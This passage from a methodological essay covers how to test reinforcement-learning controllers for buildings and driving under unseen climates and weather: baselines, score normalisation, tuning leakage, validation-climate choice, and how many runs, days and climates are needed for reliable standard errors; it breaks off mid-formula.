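If an episode counts as a success whenever the car arrives, a car that hits things on the way can still pass. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, NoCrash, in which any collision above a set force ends the episode as a failure. NoCrash kept the two towns and the split of four training weathers and two test weathers. It has three levels of traffic, with 25 episodes at each.

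Reinforcement learning soon did much better on the original benchmark. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) reports a perfect score on all the tasks under the test weathers. Its first agents had trained in every weather, so none was left to hold out, and the main paper reported results only for the training weathers. The researchers then retrained with the benchmark's own split and added the test-weather results. A designer who wants to test on unseen weathers has to reserve them before training starts.

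More recent work often changes one thing at a time. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The changes are to objects, layouts and the behaviour required, not to weather. Across seven learned driving systems, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The researchers also tested a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's internal data and that they had extended to handle the new situations. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This shows that the changed routes were still drivable, so most of the drop came from the learned systems rather than from harder routes. A building test could pair episodes in the same way, starting both on the same date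 and at the same indoor temperature.

Reinforcement-learning studies in CARLA don't all follow the original split. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies in Towns 1 to 10 with varying traffic and weather, which makes scores hard to compare between papers. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains in Towns 5 and 6 and tests in Towns 3 and 4, always at clear noon. This isolates the effect of the town, and the paper says that its results do not cover changes in weather.

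New towns can be very hard for these agents. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three agents trained in Town 2 averaged success rates of 5.8% to 14.3% across four other towns. Adding new weather to that test would reveal little if success were the only measure, because the rates are already near zero. A measure such as collision speed could still get worse when the weather changes. The agent with the lowest average success also had the lowest average collision speed, 4.9 km/h against about 11 for the other two.

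### Five factors at once

The most detailed recent study of combined changes is Mallak and Maalouf's *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026). They varied the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of traffic, changing up to three at once. They trained their driving policies by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Each test used 100 episodes, and an episode succeeded if the car got through all 200 steps, or just under seven seconds of driving.

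One of their policies used image features from a large pretrained vision model and was trained on rural roads on dry summer days. Its results give a clean two-by-two comparison.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

The interaction is +32.1 points, and a floor effect cannot explain it. The policy did much better in the city at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make the edges of the road visible again. The streets may also have differed, because their simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, and the night recordings may not follow the same roads as the day ones. The policy also did better in the city in rain (80.7%) than in dry weather.

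Changes of season and time of day appeared to compound each other. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81%, while going from day to night alone cut it by 31% on average. But only a policy trained in spring can be tested on the change from spring to summer, and the spring-trained policy was weaker overall. With the same amount of training data, it averaged 45.4% across all the changed conditions, against 52.4% for the summer-trained policy, so some of the 81% drop may reflect that policy's weakness rather than the combination of changes. Measuring the interaction properly requires testing the same policy in all four combinations of season and time of day.

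The number of changes was a poor guide to difficulty. The policies with pretrained image features did slightly better with three changes than with two.

### Weather in the image and weather in the load

A result about rain in a driving simulator says little about cold weather in a building, because the weather enters the two problems at different points. Write s for the state of the system, a for the action, w for the weather and o for what the agent observes:

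o = g(s, w)

next s = f(s, a, w)

In a camera-based driving test, the weather mainly changes g. Low sun and wet roads alter the image, but the steering that keeps the car in its lane stays the same. In a building, the weather changes f. The agent receives an accurate outdoor temperature, but the right action changes, possibly from cooling to heating.

The driving agent therefore has to respond the same way when weather changes the image, while the building agent has to adjust its response when the readings change. An agent that learned to ignore the weather could drive very well but would be useless for heating. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, features from pretrained vision models raised average success in changed conditions from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. Those features help a policy recognise a road in unfamiliar light, but there is no reason to expect them to help a thermostat,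 which already measures the temperature.

Real weather can change both what an agent observes and what its actions do. Rain makes a road slippery as well as shiny, but the CARLA settings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe do not include tyre grip. A good score in simulated rain is therefore evidence that the agent can see in rain, but not that it can brake on a wet road. In building control, direct sun on an outdoor thermometer can distort the reading without changing the air temperature.

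A simulator lets the tester separate the two effects. CARLA can supply exact distances and object labels instead of camera images, so the tester can train a second agent on that data and check whether new weather still lowers its score. In a building simulator, the tester can simulate the new city's weather but limit the outdoor and ground temperatures shown to the agent to the range it met in training. If this improves the score, unfamiliar readings caused at least part of the harm.

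Qu and colleagues also tested their robust methods on changed observations in the computer game StarCraft II, where they added noise to each agent's reading of the enemies' positions. The robust agents won more often than the ordinary ones when the safety margin was small, but large margins made them too cautious. This supports using the methods when observations are noisy, but it doesn't show whether they work in a new climate.

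### Choosing which cells to run

For two changes, running all four cells is nearly always worthwhile because testing takes much less computation than training. Qu and colleagues' 60 policies take 36,000 training episodes. One more test cell of 50 episodes per policy adds 3,000, and these run faster because the agents are not learning. Their six cities and two periods make 12 cells, of which they ran eight, leaving out Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso and Seattle in the second period.

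With more factors, there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Mallak and Maalouf's five factors have 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96. A reasonable minimum is to test the training conditions, each change on its own, and the full combination expected in use. For five factors with two settings each, that is seven combinations out of 32. If the score for the full combination is far from the prediction based on the separate effects, the tester can add pairs of changes to find out why. If it is close, large interactions are less likely, although positive and negative ones could still cancel out.

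The first pairs to add are those that push the same input in the same direction. A northern city and a winter month both lower the outdoor temperature, and together they may take it well outside the training range when neither does alone. The interaction may not be negative, however. *Beyond Invariance* (2026), a study of models that combine several kinds of data, measured the interactions between pairs of six factors and found eight positive and seven negative.

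Standard statistical designs that halve the number of cells need care for the same reason. One such design for place, season and weather type tests each change alone and all three together. It estimates the effect of place by comparing the two cells in the new place with the two in the old one, but that estimate also includes half of the interaction between season and weather type. If that interaction lowers the score by 0.2, the new place will look 0.1 worse than it is.

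## Choosing baselines, scores and tuning rules

A policy's returns in different places and periods are hard to compare, because some weather is easier to handle than other weather. The tester therefore needs baselines, meaning other controllers run in the same weather, and a way to turn returns into comparable scores. The tester also needs rules for tuning, because a climate used to choose a method's settings is no longer fully unseen.

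### Easy climates and good agents

In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) trained one agent in each of three climates, cool (Washington state), mixed (New York) and hot (Arizona), then tested every agent in all three. The agents learned with SAC, a standard method that reuses old experience, and set the heating and cooling thresholds of a simulated five-zone office for a year. The table gives the mean reward per step, and values closer to zero are better.

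| Test climate | Trained in cool | Trained in mixed | Trained in hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| Mixed | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Hot | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

Every agent earned its best reward in the cool climate, including the two that had never trained there. The agent trained in Arizona was the worst of the three in Washington, but its generalisation gap there was −0.196, which would suggest that it works better in Washington than at home. Most of the variation in the table comes from the weather, because changing the test climate changes an agent's reward by 0.20 to 0.26, while changing the agent within a test climate changes the reward by at most 0.03.

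Manjavacas and colleagues warn that a reward of −0.4 in hot weather could be as good as −0.2 in cool weather, because the equipment consumes less when heating than when cooling. They recommend comparing agents within each test climate. Heating may seem to use less energy because the office heats with gas and cools with electricity, and the energy term in the reward appears to count only electricity. A comparison between climates needs an energy term that covers every fuel.

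The local agent did best in each test climate, but the margins are small and each agent comes from a single training run, so another random seed might change the ranking.

### Rule-based controllers

Running a rule-based controller in the same weather shows how hard that weather is and whether a learned agent improves on a simple rule. In the five-zone office, the rule used one pair of fixed thresholds from June to September and another pair for the rest of the year. It scored −0.198 in the cool climate, −0.284 in the mixed one and −0.416 in the hot one, better than every agent in the table. The agents lost little when they moved between climates, but by this measure none of them was worth installing in place of the rule.

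The result of such a comparison depends on how good the rule is. The schedule that Goldfeder and colleagues used was inefficient, and Yu and colleagues' default settings never switched the cooling on. Taboga and colleagues took more care with theirs, using a reactive controller that follows an industry guideline and sets the airflow from the current temperature error and the accumulated past error. They tuned it on the test buildings themselves, which gives it an advantage over any agent that has not encountered those buildings. But they tuned it for temperature alone, so it is a weaker baseline when the reward also penalises energy use.

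A rule can also be much stronger in one season than in another. Taboga and colleagues trained agents on eight individual houses with a constant target temperature. The agents' median penalty was 9% of the reactive controller's in one season and 323% in the other. These ratios don't show how much of the change came from the agents or the controller, so a paper should also report the controller's own returns.

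Qu and colleagues compare their methods only with other learned agents. A simple thermostat might do well in their test, judging by the imaginary small-office room from the first section. Suppose the thermostat applies 15% of the zone's 8,000 watts, or 1,200 watts, for each degree the room is below its target. When it is 0 °C outside, the room loses about 680 watts of heat, so it would stay about 0.6 °C below the target.

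In New York, the ordinary VDN agents had an average penalty of 17.5 per step, nearly all of it for temperature error. If all zones were equally far from the target, each would be off by almost 8 °C in a five-zone building and by 3.6 °C in SustainGym's 23-zone large office. For the robust version based on total variation, the errors would be about 5 °C and 2.4 °C. This does not prove that a thermostat would do better, because a full building is more complicated than one imaginary room. Running a thermostat through the same test would show whether it does, and requires no training.

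### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building and a forecast to plan the next few steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The version that Yeh and colleagues wrote for SustainGym's building task minimises the total penalty over a window of w steps,

Σ_k [(1 − β)‖a(k)‖ + β‖T_target − T(k)‖]

where k runs over the steps in the window and the other symbols are those of the reward. The planned temperatures have to obey the simulator's own equations. This controller has a complete model of the building and perfect forecasts of the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunshine and the occupancy.

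No real controller has such information, so this kind of MPC is better treated as an estimate of what is achievable in a given climate than as a competing controller. It is useful in a climate test because it is not trained on any weather. It receives the forecast for the city it is tested in, so if its return is lower in Tucson than in New York, the cause is harder rather than unfamiliar weather.

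It is not a strict upper limit, because it ignores everything beyond its window. With a one-hour window, it would not account for the benefit of cooling a heavy building before a hot afternoon.

A fair comparison between MPC and a learned agent should give MPC a realistic forecast and a model fitted to data. Even with these limits, MPC can be a strong baseline. Yeh and colleagues found that, on the SustainGym tasks where they had MPC, it tended to perform more consistently than most of the learning methods. Their MPC for electric-vehicle charging planned with real forecasts of the grid's carbon emissions, which become less accurate further ahead.

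### Reference agents

A reference agent trained in the test conditions helps explain why a transferred agent does poorly there. If the reference agent also does poorly, the weather is probably hard to handle. If it does much better, the transferred agent's unfamiliarity with the conditions is the likelier cause. Yeh and colleagues ran this comparison on four tasks.

| Task | Transferred agents trained in | Test conditions | Reference agents, compared with transferred agents |
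|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Summer | Winter | Much better |
| Electric-vehicle charging | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Generally slightly better |
| Data centre | Carbon intensity of May 2019 | Carbon intensity of May 2021 | About the same |
| Power plant | No wind power on the grid | 300 megawatts of wind power | Worse |

In the power-plant task, the agent runs three gas turbines and a steam turbine to meet local demand for electricity and steam. It pays for fuel, for changing output quickly and for any demand it fails to meet. Wind power makes the remaining demand for electricity more erratic. In the windy test, agents that had trained without wind did better than agents that had trained with it, whether one agent ran the whole plant or four agents shared it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the erratic demand made the windy conditions harder to learn in. (One sentence of their appendix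 calls the windy data out-of-distribution even though the test itself was windy, so a mix-up of labels is possible.)

A reference agent therefore shows what one training procedure achieved in the test conditions, which may be less than a transferred agent can achieve. In a similar case, Manjavacas and colleagues found that an agent trained in the hot climate, then the mixed one, then the cool one did better in the cool climate than the agent trained only there. It may simply have had more training, since it trained in three climates. When they reversed the order, the agent did worse in the cool climate than all three single-climate agents, apparently because it had forgotten much of what it learned there.

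Some reference agents are too weak to be useful. In the charging task, most of the learning methods did no better than random actions, so we can learn little about the shift from the small difference between the two groups. Taboga and colleagues trained and tested agents in the same retail stores, and these agents beat the reactive controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. Their median penalties were two to three times the controller's. An agent that matched them in an unseen store would still be a poor controller.

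A tester should give reference agents the same training budget and number of seeds as the other agents, and run a rule-based controller alongside them.

### Ratios and regret

Taboga and colleagues put different buildings on one scale by dividing an agent's return by the reactive controller's return over the same period:

ratio = J(π) / J(rule)

Both returns are negative, so this is a ratio of penalties and lower is better. A ratio of 0.8 means that the agent's penalty was 20% smaller than the controller's. If both returns were positive, higher would be better, and if returns can have either sign, the ratio has no consistent meaning. The ratio also becomes unstable when the controller is nearly perfect. If the controller's penalty is 1 and the agent's is 3, the ratio is 3, even though a penalty of 3 may be trivial for a whole day.

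Normalised regret avoids the problem of sign by using two fixed points in each climate:

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_floor)

J_best is the highest return any tested controller achieved in that climate, and J_floor is the return of a poor controller, such as one that acts at random. A controller that matches the best has a regret of 0, and one that does no better than the floor has a regret of 1. Lower regret is better whether returns are positive or negative. Adding a constant to every return leaves the regret unchanged but changes the ratio.

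The next table shows these measures for Manjavacas and colleagues' agent from Arizona. The rule was the best controller in all three climates. The random controller earned −0.601 in the cool climate, −0.715 in the mixed and −0.735 in the hot.

| Test climate | Reward | Ratio to the rule | Normalised regret | Shortfall from the local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | −0.258 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.032 |
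| Mixed | −0.366 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Hot | −0.454 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0 |

The agent does worst in Arizona by raw reward but best there by the other three measures, as one would expect, since it trained in that climate. Its worst climate is the mixed one by regret, but the cool one by the ratio and the shortfall. No single scale completely removes the effect of difficulty, so a paper should also report the raw returns of every controller, including the floor, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

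### Percentages that depend on a constant

The constant in Qu and colleagues' score, (return + 9,000)/9,000, is the same in every city, so the score does not correct for how difficult each city is. The constant also affects any percentage calculated from the scores. In the combined test in New York, the ordinary VDN agents score 0.440 (a return of −5,040) and the robust version based on total variation scores 0.627 (a return of −3,357). The table shows the same two returns scored with other constants.

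| Constant | Ordinary | Robust | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.160 | 0.441 | 175% |
| 9,000 | 0.440 | 0.627 | 43% |
| 12,000 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 24% |

The penalty falls by 33% in every row. This percentage is more meaningful than the percentage change in score, because a penalty of zero means that every zone is on target and no energy is used, whereas a score of zero only means a return of −9,000.

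Qu and colleagues report that their robust methods achieved 10–40% higher average reward than the ordinary ones in this test. That range roughly fits the total-variation version, whose gains look like this on the two scales:

| Scheme | Rise in score | Fall in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 43% | 33% |
| QMIX | 9% | 8% |
| QTRAN | 12% | 23% |

The gain with QTRAN is slightly larger than the gain with QMIX when measured by score, and almost three times as large when measured by penalty. QTRAN's gain looks small as a percentage of the score because ordinary QTRAN already scored 0.654.

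Percentage changes in a penalty can mislead in the other direction when the penalty is small. In the Tucson season test, robust VDN raises the score by 2% and cuts the penalty by 17%, but the difference is only about 0.7 per step. Reporting the difference in return, or preferably in degrees, avoids both problems.

### Comfort and energy

A return adds up comfort and energy using weights that the designer chose, and a building owner may weight the two differently. Manjavacas and colleagues also trained agents to cool a simulated data centre. One learning method, TD3, earned more reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates and used 4% to 6% less power. However, the temperature under TD3 was outside the recommended range 15% to 30% of the time, while the rule-based controller almost always kept it within the range.

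In the hot climate, the agent saved power by keeping temperatures within 0.7 °C of the upper limit. Operators would disagree about whether that is acceptable, and they need to see comfort and energy separately to decide.

Energy use alone is also a poor score. In the five-zone office in the cool climate, the random controller used 25% less power than the rule-based controller, but the temperature was outside the comfort range 63% of the time.

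Giving energy the same weight in every building does not produce the same balance between energy use and comfort. Taboga and colleagues scaled their energy penalty by the reactive controller's usual consumption to make the weight comparable between buildings. Even so, at a high weight the agents in the small office turned the heating and cooling off, while temperatures in the medium office hardly changed.

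Annual averages can hide a failure in one season that monthly figures would make obvious. In the New York office, the TD3 agent let the temperature leave the comfort range for 33.43% of the year. The comfort range rises from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C from June to September, which is 33.42% of the year. This near-exact match suggests that the agent kept the building too cool all summer and comfortable for the rest of the year. Manjavacas and colleagues describe the same problem in their SAC agent, which usually kept the temperature below the summer minimum.

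For each test climate, a report should give the share of occupied hours outside the comfort range, how many degrees outside it the temperature went, and the energy used, broken down by fuel. Monthly values are worth adding when the test covers more than one season.

### Worst cases and tails

An average return can also hide a few very bad days. Suppose controller X has a penalty of 10 on each of 50 days, while controller Y has a penalty of 5 on 45 days and 55 on the other five. Both average 10. If Y's five bad days are the coldest of the winter, few owners would choose Y.

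The mean of the worst tenth of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, distinguishes X, at 10, from Y, at 55. With Qu and colleagues' 50 test episodes, it would be the mean of the worst five. The single worst day is easier to explain, but it tends to get worse as the tester runs more days, so it is unsuitable for comparing tests of different lengths. It also helps to list the dates and weather of the worst episodes, because they may all come from one cold spell.

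A policy's score in its worst test climate should appear beside its average across all test climates. Taboga and colleagues tested an agent trained on many houses on 100 unseen ones. It failed badly in a few, but the median return did not show this. The failures appeared only when they plotted the temperature error for every house. Agents trained individually on each test house had no such failures, which suggests that those houses were controllable and that the problem was in the transfer.

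### Which method has seen which climate

A comparison between methods is easiest to interpret if all of them have had the same exposure to the test climates. The methods in Qu and colleagues' climate experiment did not have the same exposure.

| City | Ordinary methods | Robust methods | GroupDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | Training | Training | Training |
| Tampa, Honolulu | Unseen | Choosing the robustness margin | Training |
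| El Paso, Seattle | Unseen | Unseen | Training |
| New York | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

Tampa and Honolulu still appear in the published results as test cities. This is tuning leakage, and it can make a method look better through luck alone. Suppose five values of ρ, the number that sets the margin, are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 0.023 above the true value. The ordinary methods have no ρ to tune, so this selection doesn't inflate their scores. The size of the effect in Tampa and Honolulu is unknown and may be small, but the robustness gains there are weaker evidence than the gains in New York.

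The difference in training data, by contrast, should have favored GroupDR in El Paso and Seattle, because GroupDR also used its five training cities to estimate the worst reward it might receive. Any win over it in those two cities is therefore more impressive.

GroupDR may be a poor match for this test because it guards against differences in reward between environments, and SustainGym uses the same reward formula in every city. That may help explain GroupDR's low scores in the Tucson season test.

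### Choosing a validation climate

Any method with adjustable settings needs some weather to tune them on. Using weather from the training city may favour settings that suit familiar conditions, and using weather from the test city means the test climate is no longer unseen. A separate validation climate avoids both problems, provided nobody later presents it as a test climate.

The validation climate should differ from the training climate about as much as the test climate does. Tampa's and Honolulu's climates are much closer to Tucson's than New York's is. They are also warm, so validating on them doesn't show how well a policy performs when heating becomes the main task.

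According to Qu and colleagues, the best margin depends on the size of the shift. A ρ chosen in Tampa and Honolulu may therefore be too small for New York. If so, the published New York scores understate what the robust methods can do. Buffalo or Denver, both on SustainGym's list, would have provided a colder validation climate while keeping New York out of the tuning.

### Rules from image classification

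Researchers in image classification met the same problem when they trained models on some kinds of pictures, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on others, such as sketches. They call each kind a domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings. The paper's software, DomainBed, compared methods under three such rules, which translate to climates as follows.

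| DomainBed's rule | Equivalent in a climate test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Choose settings by their score on held-out days from the training cities | May favour settings that work only in familiar weather |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Leave out each training city in turn, choose the settings that do best on average in the city left out, then retrain on all of them | Needs several training cities and many more runs |
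| Test-domain validation | Choose settings by their score in the test city | The test city is no longer unseen |

When every method received the same tuning effort, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods meant to beat it. Many of the earlier gains apparently came from unequal tuning or inconsistent selection rules.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a later collection of datasets with realistic shifts, supplied separate validation domains. In its tumour-detection task, the training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) improved on ordinary training in DomainBed's tests by averaging the network's weights over many points in training. The earlier finding that nothing beat ordinary training is therefore out of date, but the case for equal tuning and a stated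 selection rule still holds.

Qu and colleagues' design cannot use the leave-one-domain-out rule because it has only one training city.

### Choosing a checkpoint

An agent's performance often rises and falls during training, so the tester has to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to test. A tester who runs every checkpoint in New York and reports the best result has used the test city to select the policy. DomainBed limited this problem, even under its test-domain rule, by allowing only the final checkpoint for each choice of settings.

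Manjavacas and colleagues evaluated each agent after every four training episodes and kept the best version. They ran these evaluations in the agent's own training climate, so nothing leaked from the other two climates. But this selection gives the local agent a further advantage in its training climate, because it keeps the version that performed best in that particular weather. This may explain part of the local agents' lead in the cross-climate table.

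Yeh and colleagues also selected models by training performance. For the charging and power-plant tasks, they tried three learning rates with three seeds each and kept the best model. This also avoids leakage, but the result describes the best of several runs rather than a typical one, so an owner who trains a single agent should expect worse performance.

Before training, the designer should write down the settings to try, the number of trials for each method, the validation climate and the checkpoint rule. If a robust method gets five values of ρ, the ordinary method should also get five trials, perhaps with different learning rates. The designer should then run the test climates once, with every setting fixed. If a fault in the code forces a second run, the designer should report the fault and both results.

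## How many training runs, episodes and climates are needed

The total-variation version of VDN scored 0.187 above ordinary VDN in New York, and the total-variation version of QMIX scored 0.021 above ordinary QMIX in the Tucson season test. Each figure comes from five training runs per method and 50 one-day episodes per run, and a different set of runs or days would have produced different figures. Whoever designs a test therefore has to decide how many runs, days and climates to use, and readers have to judge whether a reported gain is larger than the noise.

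### Where the variation comes from

A score can be high because the climate is easy, because the training run happened to produce a good policy, because that policy happens to suit that climate, or because the test days were mild. For run s on day d in climate c, this can be written as

Y = μ + climate_c + run_s + (run × climate)_sc + day_cd

where μ is the overall average and the other terms are departures from it. Suppose the tester runs S policies in C climates, using the same E days in each climate for every policy. If the departures are independent, the variance of the mean score is

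Var = σ²_climate/C + σ²_run/S + σ²_run×climate/(SC) + σ²_day/(CE)

Each σ is the standard deviation of one kind of departure. The day term does not shrink as S grows, because a hard day lowers the score of every run. The climate term belongs in the sum only if the claim is about climates in general. For a claim about New York alone, New York's difficulty is part of what the test is meant to measure.

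The table assumes standard deviations of 0.15 between climates, 0.05 between runs and 0.10 between days, and omits the run-by-climate term. It gives each remaining term and the standard error, which is the square root of their sum.

| Claim and design | Climate term | Run term | Day term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed climate, 5 runs, 50 days | – | 0.00050 | 0.00020 | 0.026 |
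| One fixed climate, 5 runs, 100 days | – | 0.00050 | 0.00010 | 0.024 |
| One fixed climate, 10 runs, 50 days | – | 0.00025 | 0.00020 | 0.021 |
| Climates in general, 5 climates, 5 runs, 50 days each | 0.00450 | 0.00050 | 0.00004 | 0.071 |
| Climates in general, 5 climates, 50 runs, 50 days each | 0.00450 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | 0.068 |
| Climates in general, 20 climates, 5 runs, 50 days each | 0.00113 | 0.00050 | 0.00001 | 0.040 |

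For one fixed climate, doubling the runs helps more than doubling the test days, but it also requires far more episodes. In the design Qu and colleagues used, a training run takes 600 episodes, so five runs with 50 test days each take 3,250 episodes. Adding 50 test days per run would take another 250 episodes, while adding five runs would take another 3,250.

If the result is meant to apply to climates in general, ten times as many training runs barely change the standard error, because nearly all the variance comes from having only five climates. Adding 15 climates reduces the standard error by more than 40% and requires no further training.

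The run-by-climate term can be large. Multiplying a published standard error by √5 gives the standard deviation between the five runs. Between the Tucson season test and the combined test in New York, that standard deviation rose from 0.027 to 0.089 for ordinary VDN and from 0.018 to 0.116 for ordinary QMIX. Policies that behaved almost identically in Tucson's weather differed considerably in New York's. A designer who chooses the number of runs from the spread in the training city may therefore choose far too few, and the spread in a validation climate is a better guide.

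### How many days

A weather file contains a limited number of days, so a tester can run all of them. For days 1 to 200, that means 200 one-day episodes per policy. The day term then disappears for any claim about that file, because the days are no longer a sample. In the example above, the standard error for five runs falls from 0.026 to 0.022, nearly as low as with ten runs and 50 days, and total computation rises by only 23%.

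The day term returns if the claim is about other years in the same city. The 200 days are then a sample of the weather that city can have, and they are not independent, because warm days tend to follow warm days. Let φ be the correlation between the scores on consecutive days, after removing the normal seasonal cycle. If the correlation between days k apart is φ^k, the variance of the mean of n consecutive days is approximately

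(σ²/n) × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The n days therefore provide as much information as a smaller number of independent days, called the effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

Two hundred consecutive days are equivalent to about 35 independent days when φ is 0.7, but only 16 when φ is 0.85. In the example, the standard error would be 0.028 for a claim about other years if φ is 0.7, and 0.022 for a claim about the file itself.

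Spreading the test days out makes each one more informative. With φ at 0.7, 50 consecutive days are worth about nine independent days, while 50 days drawn at random from the 200 without repeats are worth about 23, though running all 200 is still better.

The correlation should come from the scores rather than from the temperatures. If a policy performs well on both warm and cold days, its scores may hardly depend on the weather, and their φ will then be low. Scores from a heavy building simulated continuously may have a higher φ than the weather, because the walls carry heat from one day to the next.

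The formula also assumes that correlation fades within days or weeks, so it doesn't account for differences between years, such as an unusually hot summer. Measuring those differences requires records from several years, because adding noise to copies of one year's record doesn't reproduce them.

### How many climates

Suppose a tester runs five policies on 50 days in each of five climates, which gives 1,250 daily scores. If the tester treats them as independent, the standard deviations in the example give a standard error of 0.005. The correct standard error for climates in general is 0.071, about 13 times as large.

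Other fields have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined tests of language models, some of which ask several questions about each passage of text. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. On one reading test, a standard error that allowed for this was 1.34 points, against 0.44 when every question counted as independent. The calculation adds up the departures from the mean within each group before squaring them:

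SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²

Here c labels the group, i labels a score within it, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the total number of scores. In a climate test, each climate is a group.

This formula is unreliable with only a handful of groups. With five climates, a simpler method is to average the scores in each one and treat the five averages as the data. A 95% interval based on five values extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual two, so the example's interval would be roughly ±0.2. Scores in Qu and colleagues' tests run from about 0.4 to 0.9, so an interval that wide would hardly separate a good policy from a poor one. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 12 climates, even with unlimited runs.

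*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) reports the same result for robots. Repeating the trials in each test arrangement reduces the variance only to a minimum that depends on the number of arrangements.

An experiment with a simple computer game shows how high that floor can be. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a red ball on small maps, with 30 training runs for a neural network with memory and 30 for one without. The agent from each run then played the same 64 unseen maps, which correspond to climates here. For the network without memory, the variance between maps was almost 30 times the variance between runs.

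With 64 maps, variation between maps alone gives that network's success rate a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points, so no number of training runs could narrow it to ±5 for a claim about new maps. The difference between the two networks was easier to measure, but estimating it to within ±5 points for new maps would still take 178 runs of each network, compared with 21 for a claim about those 64 maps.

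The variance formula also assumes that the climates are an independent sample from some population, but test cities are rarely chosen at random. Port Angeles and Seattle have similar weather, so together they provide less information than two independently sampled climates. For a claim about the northern United States, the designer can list the cities there that have weather files and draw the test cities from that list at random. One climate is enough if the claim is about a single named city, and the designer can add more runs and days instead.

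### Comparing methods in the same weather

When the aim is to compare two methods, both should face the same climates and the same days. A cold morning then lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. For n paired scores, the variance of the mean difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. If the two standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (One of Miller's worked examples gives a reduction of a third for this case, but Miller's own formula gives a half.)

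In the example with 5 runs and 50 days, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.037 if each method is tested on its own set of days. If they share the days, and a hard day harms both equally, the standard error falls to 0.032. Only the variation between runs remains, so testing on more days would not reduce the error further.

Pairing doesn't remove all the effect of climate, because the gain can vary from place to place, as it did for VDN between Tucson and New York. The standard deviation of the gain between climates could therefore be large, and the climate term should use it when the claim is about the average gain across climates.

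A tester can also pair training runs by giving both methods the same random seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tried this in an economic simulation in which a government learns how to set taxes. The study compared governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that could not, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version of the simulation, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the runs were analyzed as unpaired.

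The benefit of pairing runs by seed depends on what the seed controls. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 8.7 percentage points for the network with memory and 8.2 for the other. If the paired runs were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The published interval for the gap between the networks implies almost exactly this value, so pairing did not make the estimate more precise. The two networks had different numbers of weights, so the same seed could not give them the same starting point. Sharma notes that pairing can make the estimate less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated.

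Pairing can also make a test look larger than it is. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds and 10 to 50 episodes per seed. It compares methods with a sign-flip test, which estimates how often an average difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each paired difference were random. Pairs are matched by seed and episode, so five seeds with 50 episodes each give 250 pairs but only five training runs of each method. If the signs are flipped separately for every pair, the result applies to those trained policies rather than to the methods that produced them. Testing the methods requires flipping all the signs in a run together, but five runs allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Such a test needs at least six paired runs to pass the usual 5% threshold.

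### Are the robustness gains larger than the noise?

Qu and colleagues report a mean and a standard error for each method in their season test and combined test, which is enough to check the gains. Welch's test suits this purpose because it does not assume that the two methods vary equally from run to run. It calculates

t = (mean₁ − mean₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

and compares the result with a t-distribution. For two groups of five runs, its degrees of freedom, which set how wide the distribution is, are

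ν = (SE₁² + SE₂²)² / (SE₁⁴/4 + SE₂⁴/4)

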